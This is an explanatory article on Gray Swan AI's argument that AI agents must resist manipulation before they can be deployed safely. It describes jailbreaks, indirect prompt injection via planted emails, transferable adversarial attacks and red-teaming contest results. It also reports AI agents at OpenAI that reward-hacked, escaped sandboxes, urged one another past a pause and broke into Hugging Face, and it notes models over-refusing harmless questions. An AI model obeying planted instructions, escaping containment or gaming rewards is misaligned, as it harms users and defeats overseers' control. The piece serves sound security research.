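# Gray Swan AI and the case that AI safety depends on AI security

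## Gray Swan, its founders and what they mean by AI security

Gray Swan is a Pittsburgh company that looks for ways to make AI models misbehave and sells protection against those methods. It grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University and launched publicly on July 16, 2024, describing itself as "an AI safety and security company" (Gray Swan, 2024). Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which use it to stress-test their models before release, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) lists its three current products: Arena, a public contest in which people compete to break AI models; Shade, an AI system that attacks models automatically; and Cygnal, a guardrail model, which checks another model's inputs, outputs or actions against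 written rules.

Gray Swan's name plays on the "black swan", an event that nobody foresaw. Co-founder Zico Kolter explained in a June 2026 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, that a gray swan is an unlikely event that people can still see coming. He was discussing a large public breach through an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser, email or a command line. He expected such a breach to happen and to shock nobody.

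Gray Swan's business is based on the argument that AI agents must withstand manipulation and misuse before anyone can deploy them safely. Gray Swan does not appear to have published this as a "theory of change", so readers have to piece it together from company statements and the founders' talks and interviews.

### The founders

Matt Fredrikson, the chief executive, is also an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. Before turning to AI, he worked on software whose security a computer can check by formal proof. Kolter heads the university's Machine Learning Department and sits on OpenAI's board. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* lists him as chief scientist, while his web page still has his earlier title, chief technical adviser.

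Andy Zou was a founder of Gray Swan, but it is unclear whether he still holds an office there. A biographical note accompanying an April 2025 article, AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou*, calls him a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and a doctoral student of both Kolter and Fredrikson. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) still lists him under Gray Swan, as well as Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. But the company's leadership page names only Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders and leaves Zou out.

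The launch statement also listed two founders of the Center for AI Safety among the company's leaders. One was evidently Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. Pirate Wires' *California’s Controversial AI Bill* described him that month as a co-founder and chief strategy adviser of Gray Swan. Hendrycks was also a prominent supporter of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that critics alleged a conflict of interest, because the bill would have required some AI companies to use auditing tools and he had invested in a firm that built such tools. Nine days after the launch, Gray Swan (2024) replied that it took no position on the bill and would not become a compliance auditor. It added that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

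### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and plain mistakes

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through accidents, deliberate misuse by users, or the system's own aims. AI security, as the founders use the term, is the narrower work of protecting AI systems against people who try to make them misbehave.

A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get a model to do something its developer has forbidden. For example, someone asks a chatbot how to make an illegal drug, is refused, and rewords the request until the chatbot complies. Zou and a co-author recalled in AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* that quite simple tricks of this kind worked on early chatbots.

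In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker tries to hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it will read while working, such as a web page, an email or a code file. Dziemian and colleagues give the example of a person who asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. One message, a fake marketing email, contains an instruction to mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant complies and returns a harmless-looking summary, so the user never learns about the deadline. Marking mail as read is an ordinary part of an email assistant's job, so a filter that looks for forbidden content, a natural defence against jailbreaks, could easily miss this attack.

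Some writers also speak of "direct" prompt injection, where the user types in the hostile instructions. One of the founders objected to that usage in the Latent Space interview because "you can't prompt-inject yourself". On this view, "prompt injection" should refer only to what somebody else does to your system.

An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The founders said in the same interview that some customers come to Gray Swan after an agent has erased a production database, the live data that a business runs on, apparently at random. This is a safety failure without a security breach. Gray Swan counts such mistakes as part of its business too, and its *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists "Alignment & Control" alongside "Robustness & Security" among the company's research areas. Still, the founders' case differs from ordinary quality control because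 it involves an attacker.

Ordinary tests measure a model's average behaviour. A tester collects inputs that resemble everyday use, runs the model on them and reports how often it does the right thing. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps to its rules in the worst case, when an attacker searches for inputs that make it break them. A model that misbehaves on one input in a million will have an excellent average score, and most users will never see a failure. But an attacker who finds that input can make the model fail every time by sending it repeatedly.

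To put the same point in symbols, let f(x) be 1 if input x makes the model break a rule and 0 otherwise. An ordinary test estimates the average of f over typical inputs. Robustness depends on the maximum of f over all inputs the attacker can send, which is 1 if even one of them makes the model break a rule.

Nobody can compute the maximum for a large language model, because there are too many possible inputs. Testers rely on red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The founders describe this as an optimisation problem in which testers choose a bad outcome and search for an input that produces it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model break a stated rule. It depends on the attackers' skill and patience as well as on how well the model resists attack. One successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness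 exists, but a better attacker may succeed where a thousand earlier attempts failed.

### Securing AI and using AI for security

Gray Swan's security work concerns the risks that a business takes on when it adopts AI. The founders often have to distinguish this from the use of AI to find flaws in ordinary software. AI models are good at that, which helps both the people who break into networks and the people who defend them.

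The founders gave Latent Space several reasons for distinguishing AI security from traditional cybersecurity. AI systems have weaknesses of their own, and an attacker can trick them somewhat as one would trick a person, without breaking into anything. Programmers know how to fix a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, but there is no comparable fix for a model that follows the wrong instructions. Failures can also be correlated, because so many people use the same few models. One weakness in a popular coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code exposes everyone who runs it.

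AI security and cybersecurity overlap in practice. A hijacked AI agent with access to a company's network is also a cybersecurity problem. Gray Swan's founders recommend their own products alongside the standard precautions of isolated environments, proper authentication and limits on what an agent can reach.

"AI security" can also mean protecting the AI system itself from hackers. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker pointed out that anyone who gains access to a model can remove many of its safety measures fairly easily, and concluded that "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Gray Swan's position sounds almost identical but rests on a different threat. Fredrikson and Kolter mostly have in mind attackers who only supply text or images for the model to read and never touch its internals.

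### The attack paper of 2023

This line of research began with image recognition. By 2023, researchers had known for about a decade that tiny changes to an image, sometimes too small for a person to notice, could make a recognition system mistake an orange for a banana. Kolter and Fredrikson had both worked on such attacks for years. That July, they and four co-authors, including their student Zou as first author, extended this work to chatbots in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

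Developers had by then trained their chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and they called this training "alignment". More broadly, alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers, its users or people at large intend. Zou and colleagues said they used the word in the narrow sense, though they expected their results to apply to other alignment goals as well. People had already found plenty of jailbreaks, but mostly by hand and with much ingenuity, and earlier attempts to automate the search had achieved little. The new method automatically found attacks on small open models, whose internals anyone can inspect. The researchers then tried those attacks on commercial models whose internals they couldn't inspect.

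The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each commercial model complied with. In the last column, a request counts as a success for the attacker if at least one of several prepared attacks worked.

| Model | Asked plainly | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 66.0% |

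The middle column shows roughly what a test without an attacker would have found, and by that measure three of the five models look perfect. The column beside it shows that this result was a poor guide to how the models behave once somebody looks for failures. It also suggests that keeping a commercial model's internals secret is not enough to protect it, since an attacker can practise on an open model.

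The figures somewhat overstate how well the attack worked. Any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success, whether or not the instructions would have worked. No single attack got GPT-4 to comply with much more than a third of the requests. Claude 2 resisted the automated attacks well, although Kolter later said that a little manual effort was enough to break Claude again.

Nobody knew for certain why the attacks transferred. One of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and Zou and colleagues thought this might explain the high success rates on OpenAI's models. Kolter doubted it could explain the results on other companies' models. His best guess was that all these models were trained on much the same text.

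The researchers shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. At the end of their introduction, they wrote that developers almost never used the existing defences against attacks on image recognition, because these needed too much computing power, made the systems worse at their normal work and usually stopped only a narrow class of attack. They said it remained to be seen whether language models would follow the same course.

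### What Kolter made of it

Five months later, in his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) asked AI safety researchers whether any of this mattered. He thought yes and no were both reasonable answers. If far more capable models were on the way, alignment this brittle looked like a big problem. But a chatbot that gives dubious instructions for hotwiring a car adds nothing to what the internet already offers.

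Kolter largely accepted the second point for chatbots, but he worried about larger systems that use a language model to process text from strangers. A model can't reliably distinguish the data it should read from the instructions it should follow, so he compared giving it untrusted text to running untrusted code. Separate models that screen for harmful content could fail too. Meta had released one, Llama Guard, the week before, and Kolter's group got it to classify a harmful request as safe the same day. He acknowledged that Meta had not designed it to resist deliberate attacks.

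Kolter thought part of the problem was how developers train models to refuse. The training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and only teaches the model not to reveal it, so the right input can still draw it out. When asked what to do about this, he said nobody knew. After ten years of work on the same problem in computer vision, he was confident that the field had made little or no progress, in the sense that every defence reduced performance so much that "no one makes that trade-off".

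Kolter's reasoning was therefore partly economic. He thought defending a chatbot was probably not worth the money, but he wanted heavy investment in defending systems that act on other people's data. He called the move towards agents "genuinely worrisome". He said he used ChatGPT all the time himself, and he did not conclude that people should stop using the technology. He thought they should deploy it knowing its weaknesses, and only where they had proper mitigations or had established that a failure would do little harm.

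In December 2023 that was mostly a worry about the future. When Gray Swan opened its Arena nine months later, most AI applications were still chatbots, Fredrikson told Kahn in October 2026, but "it's not chatbots anymore."

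## The argument that agents must be secure before they can be safe

The founders' argument depends on the shift from chatbots to agents and has four steps:

1. Attackers can trick AI models through what the models read, in ways that don't work on ordinary software.
2. An agent turns a successful trick into an action. Because most people use the same few models, one weakness can also cause failures in many places at once.
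3. So it isn't safe to give private data and real powers to an agent that can't resist manipulation.
4. Work on resisting manipulation also helps against misuse and, in part, against loss of control, where an AI system acts against human intentions and people can't readily stop it.

The points about trickery and shared weaknesses hold up fairly well. The claim about private data and real powers is too strong, because companies can also limit what an agent can do. The claim about loss of control has the least evidence.

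### How a trick becomes an action

Attackers can trick ordinary software too. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects something like a name, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's data to the database separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, and there is still no equally dependable fix for them.

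Gray Swan ran a contest in which attackers could target either browser agents or human workers, and one of the founders told Latent Space that skilled attackers fooled the humans more than half the time. Some of the models did better, but leading models still fall for crude messages that no person would believe, so a company can't assume that checks designed to catch human mistakes will also catch an agent's.

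A chatbot that falls for a trick writes something it shouldn't, but an agent can send, delete or buy something. Training a model to refuse in conversation may not be enough for agents. Fredrikson discussed the AgentHarm benchmark, a set of harmful tasks for agents, with CyberScoop in September 2026. Some models that refused harmful requests in text complied once they had tools.

When everyone uses the same few models, one weakness can lead to many breaches at once. Suppose 1,000 companies run AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies suffer one in a typical year, and more than 20 would be very unusual. If all the agents share one model and one weakness, all 1,000 companies are breached together in one year out of 100, and none are in the other 99. The average is ten a year in both cases, but an economy can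 absorb ten breaches a year much more easily than a thousand at once.

Real failures would fall somewhere between these extremes. Two companies with the same model may give it different data and tools, so an attack that badly harms one may do little damage to the other. When companies share a model, its developer can also repair it for all of them. But choosing a less common model gives only partial protection. The attacks that Zou and colleagues developed on small open models in 2023 also worked on several companies' products.

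### Kolter's email assistant

In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, Kolter (2025) told Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that he would like an AI model to read and answer his email but couldn't use one yet because it could be manipulated. A stranger could email it an instruction to disregard earlier orders and send out confidential messages, such as a university's acceptance letters. The stranger could then post them online.

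Each step of this attack uses something the assistant needs for its work. It reads the stranger's message because reading mail is its job. It can find the letters because it has access to Kolter's account, and it can pass them on because it can send email.

The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": an agent takes in content from untrusted sources, has access to private data, and can send data out. As the founders explained to Latent Space, the theft needs all three. If one is missing, it fails, however easily the model is tricked. An assistant that only drafts replies can't leak the letters unless Kolter sends the draft. An assistant that reads mail only from approved senders would rarely encounter a hostile instruction, but would be of limited use to a professor who hears from strangers every day.

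The trifecta describes data theft, and other attacks do not require all three of its conditions. The assistant that hid a deadline after reading a fake marketing email did harm without sending anything to the attacker. An agent that can delete files could also do harm without sending data out.

### Whether permissions can do the work instead

In the 2025 talk, Kolter called prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption of agents". He expected companies to fix it out of self-interest, because nobody would want an agent that usually worked but occasionally posted the company's private financial statements online.

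He was wrong about adoption. By June 2026 the founders were telling Latent Space that people used AI very productively despite its vulnerabilities, much as they use ordinary software with bugs. They thought complete protection was probably not yet possible. Some engineers, afraid of falling behind, were pressing their employers to let them run OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can get very broad access to its user's accounts and computer.

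Wide adoption of agents shows that companies have other choices besides a robust agent and no agent at all. It doesn't prove that agents are safe, because companies may have accepted a risk they don't understand, and victims may keep quiet. One founder said Gray Swan knew of breaches that had caused real damage without becoming public. Outsiders can't check this, and Gray Swan has a commercial interest in saying it.

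A rough formula makes those choices clearer:

expected loss = N × p × L

Here N is the number of attacks an agent faces in a year, p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and L is the average damage when one does. Adversarial robustness reduces p. Keeping the agent away from untrusted content reduces N, while tighter permissions and isolation from the rest of the network reduce L. If N or L is close to zero, a company can tolerate a model that is easily fooled. The founders' claim is therefore strongest where a company wants an agent both to read strangers' content and to hold valuable powers, as many of the most useful agents do.

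In 2025, Kolter himself wanted developers to restrict the actions an agent could take, and he thought very few labs were trying to give their systems full autonomy. Shlegeris doubted that such limits would last. He had built an agent that ran each command only after he pressed a key, and the obvious next step was to remove the key press. He said it would be very annoying to do all his work with an AI that had no more access than a contractor he barely trusted.

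The founders described the same pressure to Latent Space a year later. Agents commonly run with all of their user's permissions. Many companies already struggle to manage access rights for their human staff, and they have made little progress on deciding what an agent should be able to do on an employee's behalf. Asking for the user's consent each time is a weak safeguard, because people get used to saying yes. One founder expected the first improvement to be separate profiles, so that an agent with access to someone's work accounts can't also reach their personal email.

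Permissions also matter when the attacker is already inside a company. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the exchange's own report. The attackers compromised an engineer's computer through a sham recruitment process, then used it and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two other developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets.

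There is no public evidence that this was the big prompt-injection breach that Gray Swan's founders had predicted. Constantin does not mention prompt injection, and the facts fit a simpler explanation, in which intruders with an employee's access used a tool that the employee could use. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the use of the victim's own AI was new, and that the other steps, including the abuse of an overly broad permission, were classic ones that needed no AI model. If the attackers gave the tool orders as an employee would, a model that ignores instructions from third parties would not have stopped them, though narrower permissions might have.

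Permissions and isolation can therefore provide much of the security that agents with narrow jobs need, but they protect a general assistant less because its usefulness depends on broad access.

### Three stages of risk

The founders connect manipulation to the wider aims of AI safety mostly through Kolter's view of how the risks develop. In the 2025 talk, Kolter described three stages. First, third parties hijack the agents that other people use. Next, models become capable enough that malicious users can do far more harm with them, for example by building biological weapons or exploiting unknown software flaws. Finally, the AI itself does harm. By this he meant loss of control, including AI that improves itself without human restraint, rather than an agent sending the wrong file by mistake.

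Kolter said these risks would develop "in exactly that order", but insisted that people should start work on all of them now because the later ones are so much larger. He said that his academic work dealt mainly with hijacking and misuse, that he had long considered loss of control very hypothetical, and that it probably needed more research.

By late 2025, Kolter was using four categories, which a Carnegie Mellon University podcast lists as security threats (such as prompt injection), effects on society, catastrophic misuse, and uncontrollable superintelligence. The added category, effects on society, covers jobs, the economy and mental health. Protecting agents from attackers does little for someone who loses a job to AI, so the longer list shows more clearly that security is only one part of AI safety.

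Kolter claimed only a modest connection between his three original stages. He said that models that follow directions better are easier to control, so progress on hijacking and misuse should make loss of control less likely. But he acknowledged that such progress is "not the solution either".

The connection to misuse is fairly direct, because jailbreaks and prompt injections are both inputs that make a model break a rule. But to resist an injection, a model must obey its user and ignore instructions from anyone else, whereas to prevent misuse it must sometimes refuse its user. Someone also has to decide what the model should refuse, and decide well, because a more robust model will follow bad rules as reliably as good ones. Kolter thought this still needed work, since knowledge that could help build a biological weapon can also help develop a vaccine, and he did not want developers to strip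 all biology out of their models.

Kolter said there was no science for measuring how much any piece of research reduced the risk of loss of control, and that people were judging it by "vibes".

### Models that train and check other models

The research organisation FAR.AI had already made a more specific case for robustness in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Many alignment methods use one AI model to train or check another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The main model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The score of an answer y has two parts:

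predicted rating(y) = true rating(y) + error(y)

An answer can score well because people would like it or because the reward model greatly overrates it. Training pushes the main model towards both kinds of answer. It poses the same worst-case problem as an outside attacker, because it also searches for the reward model's weaknesses.

FAR.AI expected reward models to have such weaknesses because even very strong AI systems did. Its researchers had trained a program that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, a Go-playing system. Training the program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers gave a 20% chance that anyone would solve robustness before AI transformed society, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would.

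The article only partly supports Gray Swan's approach. FAR.AI worried most about the helper models that train and check the main model, and thought that a well-aligned main model would not necessarily be dangerous just because outsiders could exploit it. Gray Swan mostly tests main models, although its guardrail model is closer to the helpers FAR.AI had in mind. FAR.AI was also more enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the helpers are flawed. It noted that many researchers had already worked on robustness, with only modest progress.

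One reply to the article was that training needs robustness less than it needs sample efficiency, which is how much a model learns from each human rating. On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the answers that the main model currently gives. When the main model starts to exploit an error, people rate the bad answers poorly, and the reward model learns from those ratings. Developers also commonly subtract a penalty from the score when the main model drifts far from its starting point, which keeps it closer to answers that the reward model can judge. A fragile reward model then mainly means that developers need more human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer. The remaining failures should make the main model less useful but not dangerous.

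This is persuasive as long as people can recognise the bad answers and correct them in time. Correction may take little work if each one teaches the reward model a general lesson, but it could take an enormous amount if people have to find nearly every error separately. A model that earns rewards for bad behaviour before anyone notices may also learn to hide that behaviour once people start correcting it.

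### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was an internal one that the company had not intended to release. The agents were looking for answers to very hard test tasks, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board came from this group.

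OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training. It found that one agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, had exploited a flaw in the testing setup to copy the original and received a high reward. Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and the training then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more inclined to use similar techniques in July. This is evidence against the idea that flawed rewards only make a model less useful. It only partly matches FAR.AI's concern, since the flaw was in a test environment and FAR.AI wrote mainly about AI overseers.

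The incident also gives some support to the claim that resisting manipulation helps prevent loss of control. OpenAI identified four contributing patterns: cheating for reward, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and agents adopting one another's goals. The last looks a lot like prompt injection. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted a message to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Training agents to distrust instructions from third parties might well have helped.

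It would probably have done little about the other three patterns. The Center for AI Safety reported that some agents recognised they were going beyond the scope of the test and carried on. They kept pursuing their goal, which is roughly what defenders against prompt injection want an agent to do. OpenAI also could not rely on isolation alone, because the agents found flaws in the shared infrastructure and got out.

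This incident makes Kolter's forecasts look worse. In June 2026, Gray Swan's founders were still waiting for the first major public breach through prompt injection. A month later, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems without any human attacker. OpenAI stopped them, so the loss of control was limited, but it suggests that Kolter's stages overlap. In February 2025, Kolter had also said that AI companies' internal systems were not yet the biggest concern and that he didn't expect this to change in the very near future. He worried more about powerful systems that anyone could use or misuse. But an unreleased model at OpenAI, where he sits on the board, caused the July 2026 incident. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic and Meta then found that their own models had also escaped supposedly sealed environments and hacked into companies.

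Fredrikson answered in his CyberScoop interview that the recent escapes happened during tests of cybersecurity capability with the guardrails off, not during safety testing. OpenAI's account of the July intrusion largely supports him. The company had reduced the safeguards to find out what its models could do, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

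But other things failed besides the guardrails. The agents had begun getting around restrictions during training in May, before the July tests. Labs will also keep testing models with reduced safeguards, because they need to know what the models can do at full strength. And detection helps only if people act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27. On-call staff traced it to agents moving through the network and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

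## Whether robustness is still unsolved, and whether larger models bring it

The founders' argument would matter much less if AI developers were about to stop attackers from manipulating their models, either by working on the problem directly or by building larger models. Kolter told Latent Space in June 2026 that robustness was still "an unsolved problem on some level", and that making a model bigger doesn't by itself make it better at resisting attacks.

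Both claims have held up, though the first needs qualifying. Nobody can guarantee that a model will resist manipulation, but the most robust models now withstand nearly all the attacks that people found earlier.

### Two meanings of "unsolved"

"Unsolved" can mean that nobody can guarantee attacks will fail, or that attacks often succeed. Gray Swan's founders compare AI with ordinary software, which has only the first problem. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) quotes an announcement about securing the Atlas browser, in which OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

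A low success rate is still a problem when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model resists 99.9% of attempted attacks. Someone who tries 1,000 times then has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 1%, the attack success rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

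Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who repeats a trick that has just failed will probably fail again, while one who learns from each failure may do better over time. So the formula gives a sense of scale, but it can't predict how long a particular agent will resist attacks.

### What human attackers can do

Attacks often succeeded in a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran in the spring of 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it, together with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other labs. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the model acted as a medical clerk who must not reveal other patients' records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart were available for appeals.

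*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Gray Swan and the British institute, reports more than 62,000 successful attacks, about 3.4% of attempts. Every model failed repeatedly. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. When the researchers replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within ten tries. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models.

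Gray Swan's next big contest, which Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026, gave attackers a harder task, which was to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. The 464 participants, competing for $40,000 in prizes, made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

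Gray Swan announced these results in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), writing that "no model came out clean". That is true, but it doesn't mention the seventeenfold difference between the best and worst models, which a company choosing an agent would want to know.

The contest results also depart from the formula. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and broke the model in 13 of them. If they had spread their attempts evenly, and each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken it in about 30. Some of the gap may come from uneven effort, but it suggests that the model was weak in some situations and much stronger in others. If so, a company's risk depends heavily on which tasks its agent does, and an average success rate is a poor measure of that risk.

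These rates don't measure how often real attacks succeed. The contestants could see the whole conversation before they attacked, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Most real attackers would have to find that out first. But the contestants got only one message per attempt, so they couldn't work on an agent gradually. Most of the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to fool.

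The labs helped sponsor and design a test of their own models, and some of their staff are co-authors. Gray Swan limited one obvious source of bias by hiding the models' names from contestants. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports that every model failed and that the models differed sharply. CAISI helped with the analysis, so its report shows that a government body stands behind the study but is not a second, independent result.

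Gray Swan's contest between browser agents and people provides a human baseline for these failure rates. Gig workers and agents did the same kinds of tasks, and attackers could use their best phishing on the people and their best injections on the agents. People ranked fourth for robustness. Skilled attackers deceived them 60% to 70% of the time, but succeeded against a couple of the models only a handful of times. Fredrikson told Latent Space that this surprised him, because he "didn't think we were there yet". The founders did not name a sponsor for the contest. Gig workers doing a stranger's task have less reason to be careful than employees guarding a company's accounts, so the contest may understate how well people resist attacks at work.

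### How much the models have improved

When Gray Swan opened its first contest in September 2024, people could jailbreak every vendor's models. Fredrikson told Kahn that people could often jailbreak open models from Chinese labs within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but usually no more than about a day. He said labs had since made their models substantially more robust. Gray Swan makes money from the remaining weaknesses, so it has little reason to exaggerate this progress.

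The change is clearest in Google's Gemini models. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their contest, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of replayed Arena attacks worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They concluded that human attackers might be nearing the limit of what they could find.

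There are two reasons for caution. First, replayed attacks are old, and Gray Swan gives participating labs the ones that worked on their models, so a low score may partly mean that developers have fixed known weaknesses. Second, Fredrikson said fewer people were both able and willing to attack the latest models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest gave skilled people a stronger reason to try, offering $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI and releasing new scenarios until November 2.

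Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become secure or the attackers had run out of ideas. They had groups of AI agents search for working injections in 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 tries per task. The table shows the share of tasks in which each model resisted every attempt.

| Model under attack | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 150 tries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 320 tries |
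|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon failed in a third of the tasks against a better attacker with more tries, although it looks perfectly secure in the first column. This is the clearest evidence that a model can do well on a test because the attacker was weak.

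The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and a real attacker might not get 320 scored tries before somebody noticed. The attacks also aimed at harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring task. The researchers chose these to test whether a model sticks to its user's instructions, not just whether it recognises danger. A model that fails here might still refuse to email out a password. In a smaller test on another benchmark, with Google's outside defences switched on, a version of the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

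Most models are well behind the best. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark from October, found that attacks compromised the agent in an average of 19.6% of runs as judged by an AI model, or 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

Resistance to misuse varies just as much between labs. In 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models with about 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly combinations of publicly known tricks. It looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which get detailed and relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in a field such as explosives. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300 each. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, so it treats the test as a minimum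 standard. A determined expert can still break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, spent most of a decade convinced that robustness was unsolvable. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over several turns. For an attack to succeed, the model has to understand the harmful aim and keep helping for thousands of words, and a monitor can catch it at any point. That reasoning applies much less to prompt injection, where the attacker may need only one ordinary-looking action.

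Some of this progress has made models less useful for harmless requests. In 2023, Kolter said nobody would accept the loss of performance that came with the known defences, but labs now accept some loss. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. Reflection AI's open model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests but complies with only 81.5% of harmless ones, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

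### What size does and doesn't bring

Kolter accepts that newer models resist attacks better. He credits training aimed at that goal, and says that size alone doesn't bring it.

The 2025 contest partly supports him. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability, but it wasn't correspondingly harder to attack. Two of OpenAI's smaller models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar abilities but very different robustness.

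Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack. But if there were no relationship, chance would still produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time (p = 0.3). Fredrikson told Latent Space that there was essentially no correlation. That slightly overstates the result, because with 13 models a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

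Kolter added that the comparison was confounded, apparently because more capable models also get more safety training. If so, some of their small advantage comes from that training, and capability alone has an even weaker effect. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to train small and large models the same way. The closest comparison in the contest was the Claude 4.5 family, where attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus, 1.0% on Sonnet and 1.3% on Haiku, in descending order of capability. Larger models may benefit more from safety training, or Anthropic may have trained the three differently.

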